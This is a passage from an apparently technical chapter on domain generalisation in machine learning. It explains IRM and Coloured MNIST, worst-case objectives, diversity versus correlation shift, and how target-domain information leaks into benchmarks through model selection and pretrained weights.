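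Both $P(X)$ and $P(Y|X)$ may differ between patients. The only assumption is that old and new patients come from the same population. This is plausible for people who visit one clinic, but less plausible for a hospital abroad when all the source hospitals are Dutch.

Blanchard and colleagues call their method domain generalisation, but in the terms used here it is adaptation at test time. Their model receives a cell together with the new patient's whole unlabelled sample, so it can classify identical cells differently in different patients. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places such methods between domain generalisation and domain adaptation. These methods work best when a patient's $P(X)$ determines that patient's $P(Y|X)$. Pathologists rely on the same condition when they sort cells by looking at unlabelled scatter plots.

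### The number of domains as a sample size

If domains are draws from a population, a study of three hospitals has a sample size of three. Suppose a detector's error varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average error over three hospitals then estimates the population average with a standard error of about 5.8 points. More slides per hospital cannot reduce this, but data from 30 hospitals would reduce it to about 1.8.

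Training has the same problem. If 100 irrelevant image features each point towards the right diagnosis in half of all hospitals by chance, about 12 of them will point the right way in all three source hospitals, and a model cannot tell these from real signs of disease. With ten source hospitals, the expected number falls to 0.1.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, prove a bound that contains both sample sizes. With $N$ source domains and $m$ examples from each, and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction, the following holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ for every model in the family $\mathcal{F}$:

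$$R^{\mu}(f) \le \hat R(f) + B(mN) + B(N), \qquad B(k) = 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_{k}(\mathcal{F}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2k}}$$

Here $\hat R(f)$ is the average training loss. The Rademacher complexity $\mathrm{Rad}_k(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well models in the family can fit random noise on $k$ data points, so it is larger for flexible families and smaller for large $k$. The penalty $B(mN)$ shrinks with every extra example, but $B(N)$ depends only on the number of domains.

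With three hospitals, 100,000 image patches from each (roughly the size of the Camelyon17 training set) and 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.008 in $B(mN)$ but 2.56 in $B(N)$. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative. It would take 20 hospitals to bring the square-root term in $B(N)$ below 1 and almost 2,000 to bring it down to 0.1. With 40,000 molecular scaffolds, the term would be about 0.02 if the scaffolds were independent draws.

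Li and colleagues also conclude that the preferable model for new domains is simpler or more strongly regularised than the one for new examples from known domains, because a flexible model can overfit to the domains in its training data. This advice is useful even where the bound's numerical value is uninformative.

The bound covers the average error over new domains, and the error on a single domain can be much higher. If the average error is 10% and the standard deviation between domains is 5 points, an inequality that Li and colleagues use guarantees only that at least 90% of domains have an error of 25% or less. The standard deviation is also hard to estimate from three hospitals. The guarantee does not hold if the target is not a random draw. Koh and colleagues chose their test hospital because its slides looked the most unusual, so the bound would not apply to it even with thousands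 of source hospitals.

### A relation that is the same everywhere

Arjovsky and colleagues make the stronger assumption that some relation between inputs and outcome holds in every domain, including the target. In one of their examples, $X_1$ is a cause of the outcome $Y$, $X_2$ is an effect of it, and the amount of random variation differs between domains. Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a coefficient of 1 in every domain, while regressing it on $X_2$ gives 0.95 in one training domain and 0.98 in the other.

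A regression on both $X_1$ and $X_2$ puts more than 90% of the weight on $X_2$, and fails in a domain where something else determines $X_2$. Matching the feature distributions across domains would not help, because the distribution of $X_1$ differs between domains even though its relation to $Y$ stays the same.

**Coloured MNIST** tests the same idea on images. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0–4 "low" and 5–9 "high", then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the final label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The digit's shape matches the label in 75% of images in all three domains.

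With equal numbers of images from the two training domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. The two cues disagree on 32.5% of the images, and colour is right in about 65% of those cases. The rule with the lowest training error therefore always follows colour. It scores 85% on new images from the training domains and 10% in the test domain. A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% on its training images and 17.1% in the test domain.

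Because ERM pools the training domains, it doesn't use the evidence that colour is a less stable predictor than shape. Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. The table gives the probability that the label is "high", depending on what the model can use.

| Cues available to the model | Colour right 90% | Colour right 80% | Same in both? |
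|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Shape indicates "high" | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| Colour indicates "high" | 90% | 80% | No |
| Both indicate "high" | 96% | 92% | No |
| Colour indicates "high", shape "low" | 75% | 57% | No |

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input for which one classifier $w$ is the best choice in every training domain at once:

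$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every source domain } d$$

Any representation that includes colour violates the condition, because the best probabilities differ between the domains. Shape and the empty representation satisfy it, and shape has the lower error. This works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. Under a loss that counted only right and wrong answers, "follow the colour" would be the best use of colour in both domains, so colour would satisfy the condition despite being 90% accurate in one domain and 80% in the other.

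A network trained with IRM scored 70.8% in the training domains and 66.9% in the test domain, even though Arjovsky and colleagues had used the test domain to choose its settings. Another network was given only greyscale images, so it could not use colour. It scored 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the test domain.

### What invariance requires

IRM needs source domains that differ in how spurious features relate to the label. If colour had predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both training domains, it would have passed the invariance test, just as shape did. With a single training domain, every representation passes (*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2020).

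Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study linear models of normally distributed data. When the unstable features behave alike in all source domains, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable ones. In one structured case where the unstable features behave differently across domains, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to $1/(N\gamma^2)$, where $N$ is the number of source domains and $\gamma$ measures the difference between them. Doubling the difference cuts the number needed per domain to a quarter, while doubling the number of domains halves it.

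More examples can therefore make up for fewer domains in this analysis, which is impossible in the bound of Li and colleagues. This is because the analysis makes a stronger assumption, that one rule holds exactly in every domain. Two very different domains may be enough to find such a rule, while estimating an average over a varied population requires many of its members. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases where the data are sufficient to identify the stable feature but no efficient algorithm can find it, if a certain kind of search problem is as hard as they assume.

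Stability in the source domains also does not guarantee stability in the target. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, show that a model can use only some of the causes of an outcome and still look invariant in the source domains. It may then fail if a cause it leaves out changes in the target. Something similar may have happened in the schizophrenia trials, if the outcome depended on how a trial treated its patients. Arjovsky and colleagues add that only prior knowledge, such as knowing that the relation is linear, can justify predictions for inputs outside the range of all the training domains.

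**The practical version of IRM** is weaker than the definition. Checking every possible classifier for every domain is too expensive, so the algorithm multiplies the model's output by a number $w$ fixed at 1 and penalises the model if changing $w$ would reduce the loss in any domain:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{d} R_d(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}\,R_d(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2$$

Suppose a model always predicts the label that colour suggests, with 85% confidence. It is overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident where colour is right 90% of the time. Rescaling its output would help in each domain, so it incurs a penalty in both.

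However, because one rescaling factor covers all images, overconfidence on some can cancel underconfidence on others. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a simple case where this happens. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains. The table gives the squared loss for each method with unlimited data.

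| Domain | ERM | IRM as defined | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour right 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour right 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour right 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

All three models choose the answer that shape indicates, so they differ only in their confidence. In the test domain, practical IRM relies on colour more than ERM does. Adding more training domains in which colour is right at least 72% of the time makes no difference. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this version of the problem, the two methods had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder than in theory, but IRM had lost its advantage.

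When data are limited, the measured reliability of shape differs slightly between domains by chance, for example 75.5% in one and 74.5% in another. Only a model that ignores the image then satisfies the condition exactly, so researchers have to choose how much variation to tolerate.

### A stated set of possible shifts

Instead of assuming a stable relation, researchers can list the shifts they consider possible and choose the model that does best in the worst of them. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of possible target distributions, the objective is

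$$\min_{f} \; \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} \; R_P(f)$$

Group DRO is the special case in which $\mathcal{U}$ contains all mixtures of the source domains. This set is too small for Coloured MNIST. The colour rule has errors of 10% and 20% in the two training domains, so its worst error is below the shape rule's 25%, and group DRO would choose colour, as ERM does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the solution to a worst-domain problem is also a candidate solution to ordinary training with some set of domain weights, so worst-domain training doesn't discover invariance.

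*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) describes risk extrapolation, a successor to Group DRO that goes beyond mixtures by favouring models with nearly equal errors in all source domains. The shape rule has an error of 25% in both source domains, so a strong enough preference for equal errors would select it.

Which rule is better depends on the target. The colour rule's accuracy equals the share of target images in which colour matches the label, so it beats the shape rule whenever that share is above 75%.

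| Assumption about the target | Colour rule | Shape rule | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical member of the population that produced the two training domains | About 85% | 75% | Colour |
| Any mixture of the two training domains | At least 80% | 75% | Colour |
| Colour may match the label anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time | 0% at worst | 75% | Shape |
| The benchmark's test domain | 10% | 75% | Shape |

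Arjovsky and colleagues chose a test domain in which the shortcut reverses. If colour had been right 85% of the time in the test domain, IRM would have lost about ten points for no benefit. Colour isn't a safe choice either, because two training domains are very little evidence about a population. Deciding whether to rely on a cue requires knowing where it comes from. The link between file size and pneumonia in the children's X-rays came from how somebody processed the images, and there was no reason to expect it at another hospital. A symptom that the disease itself produces is more likely to remain useful.

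Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use a causal diagram to state such knowledge exactly. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences, and marks identify the variables whose mechanism may differ between a given source and the target. Every unmarked mechanism must be the same in both. A search over all the target distributions that fit the diagram and the source data then finds the highest error a given classifier could have. A second procedure looks for the classifier whose highest possible error is lowest. If the diagram leaves a wide range of possible errors, more source data can't remove that uncertainty, because it concerns mechanisms that may differ in the target.

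One of their simulated examples shows that a constant error is not necessarily a low one.

| Variables the classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the outcome, plus a variable whose mechanism changes | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes of the outcome only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An effect of the outcome with a stable mechanism | 3% | 5% | 4% |

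The classifier that uses only causes has exactly the stability that IRM is designed to find, but its target error is five times that of the classifier that uses the stable effect. Choosing by source error alone would have led to the classifier that fails. Relying on the stable effect means assuming that its mechanism is the same in the target, and that assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject.

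**Quantile objectives** fall between average-case and worst-case objectives. They require low error in most domains, such as 90%, and ignore the rest. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, calls this goal "probable" domain generalisation. Suppose one model has an error of 8% in nine domains and 60% in a tenth, and another has an error of 15% in all ten. The first model has the lower average error (13.2% against 15%) and the lower error in 90% of domains (8% against 15%), but a far higher worst-case error. Choosing a quantile means deciding what share of domains the model may fail in. It also brings back the assumption that domains come from a common population, and three hospitals are too few to estimate error in the worst tenth of that population.

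### Diversity shift and correlation shift

In Coloured MNIST, the colours of the test digits also appear in training, but their relation to the label has changed. At a new hospital, the stain colour itself may not have appeared in training. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) calls a change in the relation between a familiar feature and the outcome a correlation shift. It calls the second kind of change, in which some feature values occur in only one of the two distributions, a diversity shift.

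Their definitions concern the features $z$ that do not determine the outcome. Let $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ be the distributions of these features in the source and the target. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of values that occur in only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set that occur in both:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz \qquad\qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac12\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}|p(y|z)-q(y|z)|\,dz$$

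Both measures run from 0 to 1. In Coloured MNIST, each colour makes up half of the images in every domain, so the diversity shift is 0. Colour predicts the label correctly for 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images, so the correlation shift is 0.75. If every slide from a new hospital had a stain colour that no source slide has, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift 0. If only 30% of the new slides had such a colour, and all the source colours still occurred among the rest, the diversity shift would be 0.15.

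Ye and colleagues estimated both measures for existing benchmarks, using features from a network trained to tell the source from the target. Most benchmarks had mainly one kind of shift. Camelyon17 and the image collections PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita had mainly diversity shift, while Coloured MNIST, the image collection NICO and a modified version of CelebA had mainly correlation shift. ImageNet-V2, a new test set for ImageNet, had an appreciable correlation shift even though its photographs look just like the originals to a human viewer.

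They then compared ordinary training with 15 other methods, most of which beat it on no more than one of the two groups of benchmarks. On the four benchmarks with diversity shift, ordinary training averaged 70.5% and the best of the other methods averaged 71.1%. IRM averaged 70.3% and Group DRO 68.9%.

A method that handles one kind of shift may not help with the other. IRM penalises a model for relying on a feature whose relation to the outcome varies between source domains. The penalty depends only on the source inputs, so it does not directly constrain how the model treats a stain colour absent from those inputs. Smooth extrapolation can help with a new colour, but a smooth model will still use a shortcut that works in the training data.

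Dimitriadis and colleagues tested smooth extrapolation on 40 tabular regression datasets. They removed connected regions from the middle of the training data, choosing regions that made prediction hard, and tested the models there. An additive model, which sums a smooth curve for each variable and a term for each pair of variables, lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The study covered only diversity shift. Its example of correlation shift is a column that equals the outcome in the training data but not afterwards. An additive model would be as likely as any other model to rely on that column.

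Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, traced failures to either a network's features or its final classifier. They kept the trained features fixed and refitted only the classifier, once on labelled data from the test domains and once on training and test domains together. If a classifier fitted to the test domains still does badly, the features lack the information needed. If a single classifier works for both sets of domains but the trained one does not, the features are good and training produced the wrong classifier.

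Matching features across training domains failed under both kinds of shift. On Coloured MNIST, most methods made the features similar across the training domains but not in the test domain. On Camelyon17, making the features more similar also made them less useful for identifying tumours at the new hospital.

### In what sense this is the hardest setting

Domain generalisation is the hardest setting in the sense that adding target data, with or without labels, cannot raise the lowest achievable target error if the labelled source data, the target and the measure of error stay the same. A team with the extra data can always ignore it and use the best procedure available without it.

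The argument is about the best possible procedure, but an actual method can use extra information poorly. In the WILDS 2.0 experiments, CORAL and DANN had unlabelled data and never beat ordinary training without it. The two teams can also be equally badly off, as in the earlier construction with two possible worlds.

The argument also doesn't imply that domain generalisation has the largest measured gap between source and target performance, because that gap depends on the target. If colour predicted the label correctly 95% of the time in Coloured MNIST's test domain, the colour rule would do ten points better on the target than on the source, even with no target data. Camelyon17, a domain generalisation task, has a gap of about 23 points between known hospitals and the test hospital, while CivilComments, a subpopulation shift, has a gap of 36 points between the average and the worst group.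 These figures come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the settings.

A fair comparison keeps the target fixed and changes only the information available about it. Koh and colleagues came close to this when they moved one slide from the test hospital into the training set, which raised accuracy at that hospital by about 12 percentage points.

The lack of target data also makes it harder to choose a model. In practical IRM, the penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how far the model departs from ordinary training, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to set it. On Coloured MNIST, the colour rule scores ten points higher than the shape rule on held-out images from the training domains. The shape rule would score higher only on images from a domain where the colour rule fails, and using images from the test domain for this comparison would mean using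 target data.

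## How information about the target gets into a benchmark

Researchers need labelled data from a new domain to measure a model's accuracy there. A domain generalisation benchmark therefore has to include data that, by definition, nobody has in this setting. Benchmark designers reserve this target data for the final score, which works as long as nobody uses it to change a model or choose between models.

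Leakage means that information about the test data reaches a model or its designers before the test. Mucsányi and colleagues describe four ways this happens in domain generalisation. Researchers may choose hyperparameters by their accuracy on labelled target data, or look at the target images and pick settings that seem to suit them. They may train on unlabelled target inputs, which turns the task into domain adaptation. They may also tune a method to raise its score on a public benchmark that includes the target domain.

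Researchers have long tuned models on labelled target data. VQA-CP is a dataset of questions about images in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test data. It has no official validation set, and according to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020), researchers validated many methods on the test set instead. Tuning and early stopping greatly affected accuracy on yes/no and number questions, so this practice inflated the scores.

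Mucsányi and colleagues give another example, the 2020 paper *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*. Its method, RSC, switches off some of a network's features during training. To choose which ones, its designers compared several options on PACS, a collection of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles, tested on the fourth, and averaged the scores over the four possible test styles. Ordinary training scored 79.9%, switching off random features 81.1%, and switching off the features with the largest gradients 82.9%. They kept the option with the highest score, and because every style had served as a target domain, that choice used target data from all four.

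### Is benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory?

Mucsányi and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can benchmark domain generalisation without breaking its rules. Their argument has five steps.

1. In domain generalisation, the people who develop a model have no information about the target domain.
2. Development is a closed system. Whatever a model can know comes from the data, the labels, the assumptions built into its design and the expertise of its developers. If information about the target enters from outside, the setting has changed, and a comparison with methods that lacked this information is unfair.
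3. Measuring how well a model generalises to the target takes labelled target data.
4. Researchers measure accuracy in order to compare methods and keep the better ones, and choosing between methods is part of development.
5. Using a benchmark for its purpose therefore brings target information into development, and the setting is no longer domain generalisation.

The fourth step is the most open to question. If a team tests a finished model once and publishes whatever score it gets, the score cannot have influenced that model. But other teams read the score and build on the methods that did well, so after some years the methods still in use are partly those that happen to suit the benchmark's test domains. This process is slower than when a single team tests dozens of variants on the target, so leakage is a matter of degree.

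Suppose a team tests 20 variants of a method that are equally accurate on average across new domains, but whose accuracy in any single domain varies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The variant that does best in the test domain will score roughly 3.7 points above the average there, but will have no advantage in the next new domain. As before, more data from the test domain would not remove this overestimate.

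Mucsányi and colleagues accept that researchers have to measure progress, and they suggest ways to limit how much information about the target gets into a benchmark. One is to make every choice with source data and use the target data about once per paper. Koh and colleagues give similar advice for WILDS, especially for the tumour task, which has only one test hospital.

A benchmark could also release less information with each test. A server could hide the test data and publish only the ranking of the submitted models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention adding random noise to each reported accuracy, a technique from differential privacy. Either would slow the flow of information about the target but not stop it, since researchers can learn even from a ranking which method to build on.

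Using new test domains is the most complete way to keep information about the target out of a benchmark. Slides from a hospital that joins a study after the researchers have frozen their model cannot have influenced any earlier choice. However, scores from different years then refer to different test data, which makes them harder to compare. Mucsányi and colleagues note that medicine has the same problem, since two clinical trials never enrol the same patients, and that medical researchers use statistical tests to judge whether a difference could be due to chance.

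### Three ways to choose a model in DomainBed

A team that never looks at the target still has to choose hyperparameters and a stopping point. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is itself a learning problem and requires an assumption about how the target relates to the source. They therefore consider a domain generalisation method incomplete until its designers specify how to select a model. Their testbed, DomainBed, implements three selection rules.

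| Rule | How researchers choose | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold back part of each source domain, pool these parts, and take the model with the highest accuracy on the pool | Source and target are similar |
| Leave-one-domain-out | For each setting, train one model per source domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it; take the setting with the best average and retrain on all source domains | Source and target domains come from a common population |
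| Oracle selection | Take the model with the highest accuracy on a held-back sample from the target domain | None, because the researchers use labelled target data |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include oracle selection to learn what a method could do with good hyperparameters, though they do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They evaluate each algorithm on the target sample only 20 times, once per hyperparameter setting, and do not allow early stopping. Without some limit, a researcher could train on the target data. The limit also means that an oracle score can be too low, because good settings may lie outside the 20.

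In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, using each domain in turn as the target. For every algorithm and target, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 neural networks in total. The table shows accuracy in the target domains for ERM and invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

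| Selection rule | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM's advantage over ERM depends on the selection rule. IRM leads by 11.7 points with oracle selection and by 2.1 points with leave-one-domain-out selection, but does slightly worse than ERM with training-domain validation.

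The 52% is close to what ERM should score on average if the three domains keep their original colour rates of 90%, 80% and 10%. When the target is the 90% or the 80% domain, colour predicts the label correctly only about half the time in the pooled source data, so ERM learns the digit's shape and should reach about 75%. When the target is the 10% domain, ERM learns colour and scores about 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is about 53%.

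A model that always used shape would average 75%. IRM's 70.2% with oracle selection means that it came close to this for some of the 20 settings. Training-domain validation did not pick those settings, because a model that uses colour scores higher in the source domains of the hard case. Leave-one-domain-out did worse than guessing. Coloured MNIST has only two source domains, so each trial model trained on a single one, where nothing indicates that colour is unreliable.

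With oracle selection, IRM's average is slightly higher than ERM's (69.2 against 68.9) entirely because of Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ERM, even with oracle selection.

No algorithm beat ERM's seven-dataset average by more than one point under any of the selection rules. ERM itself gained 1.9 points from oracle selection over training-domain validation. A paper that tuned its own method on target data but not its baseline could therefore report a larger improvement than any algorithm achieved over ERM's average when both used the same rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask researchers to label oracle results as such and never to compare them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

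Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found leakage in the data. Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits turned by six angles, and the usual version uses the same 1,000 digits at every angle. A model tested at a new angle has therefore already seen each test digit at other angles. They gave each angle its own digits. They also did not rotate the training images, a standard way to add variety, because that would have used their knowledge that the target differs by a rotation. They did alter the training images for real photographs, for example by changing colours. Nobody knows exactly how real domains will differ, so general knowledge about photographs is fair to use.

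### Validation on other unseen domains

In DomainBed, choosing models on data from the source domains gave better results than choosing them by leaving domains out. Koh and colleagues found the opposite tendency in WILDS. Most WILDS datasets have two validation sets, one from the training domains and one from domains in neither the training set nor the test set, such as hospital 4 in the tumour task. The table shows test-domain scores for ordinary training after tuning on each set, with standard deviations between runs in brackets.

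| Dataset and measure | Tuned on training domains | Tuned on other unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Animals at new cameras, F1 score | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Tumours at a new hospital, accuracy | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Land use, worst-region accuracy | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| Wealth in new countries, correlation | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Product reviews, 10th-percentile accuracy | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
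| Code completion, accuracy | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

Tuning on unseen domains gave better results on three datasets and equal results on the other three. The evidence is modest because each gain, including the 4.5 points on tumours, is less than twice its standard error.

Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement with DomainBed. WILDS datasets tend to have many similar domains, such as the 243 training cameras and 32 validation cameras for the wildlife photographs. DomainBed datasets often have four very different domains, and a model's accuracy on cartoons may be a poor guide to its accuracy on photos. The number of domains cannot explain the tumour result, since that task has only three training hospitals and one validation hospital. A more likely reason is that the source validation patches come from the same slides as the training patches.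 Tuning on them favoured models that fit those particular slides, giving 98.7% accuracy at the training hospitals and 65.8% at the new one.

Under leave-one-domain-out, researchers validate networks trained on fewer domains than the final network, which nobody validates before the test. In WILDS, researchers test the network that does best on the unseen validation domain, and they also use that domain to decide when to stop training. Ye and colleagues chose the WILDS procedure for their comparison of 16 algorithms. They note that leave-one-domain-out requires training many more networks when there are many source domains, and removes much of the training data when there are few.

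A separate validation domain has a drawback too, because researchers cannot train on it. For the tumour task, this means giving up one of only four available hospitals. A validation domain also helps only if it resembles the target. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Improving Baselines in the Wild* that validation and test performance were only weakly correlated on the wildlife photographs, which makes it hard to develop a model for them.

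Koh and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, and average it over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. With ordinary training, this score was higher on the validation cameras than on the test cameras (37.4 versus 31.0), but accuracy was lower (62.7% versus 71.6%). Different cameras see different species and different numbers of empty frames, so a validation set can be harder than the test set by one measure and easier by another. Irie and colleagues concluded that researchers need to tune separately for each measure.

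The ranking of methods can also change. On the validation cameras, ordinary training had a slightly higher F1 score than CORAL, the feature-matching method, with 37.4 against 37.0. On the test cameras, CORAL scored higher, with 32.8 against 31.0. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, but they are as large as many published improvements.

### Choosing a checkpoint without target data

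More recent work looks for better ways to use the source data. In *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) study how to choose between checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at intervals during training. They first prove that no rule based only on source data can pick the most accurate checkpoint for every possible target. The proof is a small version of the earlier two-worlds construction, with two targets, each a single input on which two checkpoints disagree.

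A rule can still do well on the targets that occur in practice. Liu and colleagues propose one that keeps every checkpoint whose source validation accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best, then picks the checkpoint among them with the most trustworthy probabilities on the same data. They judge trustworthiness by a loss that penalises confident mistakes and by calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

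They tested the rule on 360 training runs with five algorithms and two datasets. OfficeHome shows 65 kinds of everyday object as art, clipart, product pictures and ordinary photos, and Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different locations. The rule raised target accuracy by an average of 0.21 points over choosing the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50, so there may well be no gain. The probabilities became more reliable by a small but statistically clear amount. With the PACS runs included, 76 of 540 runs lost at least one point of accuracy.

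The first step of the rule is essential. When Liu and colleagues chose by calibration alone, they picked the untrained network in about 95% of the OfficeHome runs, and its target accuracy was around 2%. The untrained network is well calibrated because it gives all 65 objects about the same probability, which is close to its actual accuracy.

The study is also an example of handling leakage openly. Liu and colleagues fixed the 0.5-point tolerance and the two measures using source data from PACS, before running the other datasets. But they had not fixed the formula that combines the measures before seeing results on those datasets, so they describe their comparisons of formulas as exploratory.

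### Pretrained weights as a source of leakage

Most researchers who build image models start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tune it on their source domains. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that the whole pretraining dataset then becomes part of the data used to develop the model. If that dataset contains images like those in the target domain, the target is no longer unseen.

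*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by training the same network in two ways. The first retrained only the last layer on the source domains, so nearly everything the network had learned came from ImageNet. The second fine-tuned all the layers, which lets the network learn much more from the source domains. If training on the source domains helped the network generalise, full fine-tuning should do better on the target domains. The table lists target domains from OfficeHome and PACS in order of their distance from ImageNet, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (a comparison of image features, where lower means more similar).

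| Target domain | Distance from ImageNet | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, ordinary photos | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| OfficeHome, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| OfficeHome, clipart | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

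On the domains most like ImageNet, the network did better when it learned less from the source domains. On sketches, however, full fine-tuning did better by more than 30 points. A benchmark with photographs as the target may therefore mostly measure how well a method preserves what the network learned in pretraining.

Yu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on OfficeHome with other pretrained networks. Self-supervised pretraining methods such as MoCo-v2 and MoCo-v3 use the ImageNet images but not their labels.

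| Network and pretraining | Last layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, with ImageNet labels | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| ViT-B/16, with ImageNet labels | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| ViT-B/16, without labels (MoCo-v3) | 61.0% | 68.0% |

Without the labels, full fine-tuning performed best for both networks. Yu and colleagues conclude that labelled pretraining leaks more information about the target than self-supervised pretraining does.

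These results have other possible explanations. Yu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that full fine-tuning can damage good features when the shift is large. Retraining only the last layer could then perform better because the features were already good, whether or not ImageNet resembles the target. Self-supervised features may also need more adjustment before a single layer can use them, which would make full fine-tuning perform better without any difference in leakage. The table of distances is stronger evidence because it compares different targets using the same network, but the photo domains differ from the sketches in many ways besides their similarity to ImageNet.

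Yu and colleagues recommend that researchers compare methods using weights from self-supervised pretraining, or random weights where the dataset is large enough. When they compared ten algorithms this way, some rankings changed a lot. RSC, the method with the leaky ablation study, moved from seventh place with labelled pretraining to second with either kind of self-supervised pretraining, MoCo-v2 or MoCo-v3. Fishr, another specialised method, fell from third to eighth with MoCo-v2 and to sixth with MoCo-v3. First place always went to SWAD, which averages the network's weights over a stretch of training so that nobody has to pick a single checkpoint.

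The rankings from self-supervised pretraining also agreed better with those from training from scratch, with rank correlations of 0.58 for MoCo-v2 and 0.60 for MoCo-v3, compared with 0.26 for labelled pretraining. These correlations are very uncertain with only ten algorithms, and many of the averages are nearly tied. With MoCo-v3, the algorithms in second and sixth place were only 0.2 points apart.

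### Several test domains for each model

To limit oracle selection, Yu and colleagues' second recommendation is to test each trained model on several target domains. DomainBed tests each model on one, so researchers can pick different settings for each target. They have less room to tune a model to any one target if it has to do well on several.

Yu and colleagues tested this on two datasets with six domains each. DomainNet consists of pictures in different styles, such as clipart and quick drawings. NICO++ consists of photographs with different backgrounds, such as grass and water. They trained on three domains, tested on the other three, and then swapped the two groups. They measured leakage as the accuracy with oracle selection minus the accuracy with training-domain validation.

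| Target domains | One target at a time | Two at a time | Three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photos, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Choosing one model for three targets reduced the leakage by 35% to 79%, though the leakage was at most 1.3 points to begin with. On Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 18 points higher with oracle selection than with training-domain validation. Leakage through oracle selection seems to be most serious when a shortcut reverses in the target, because the settings that look best on source data then perform worst there.

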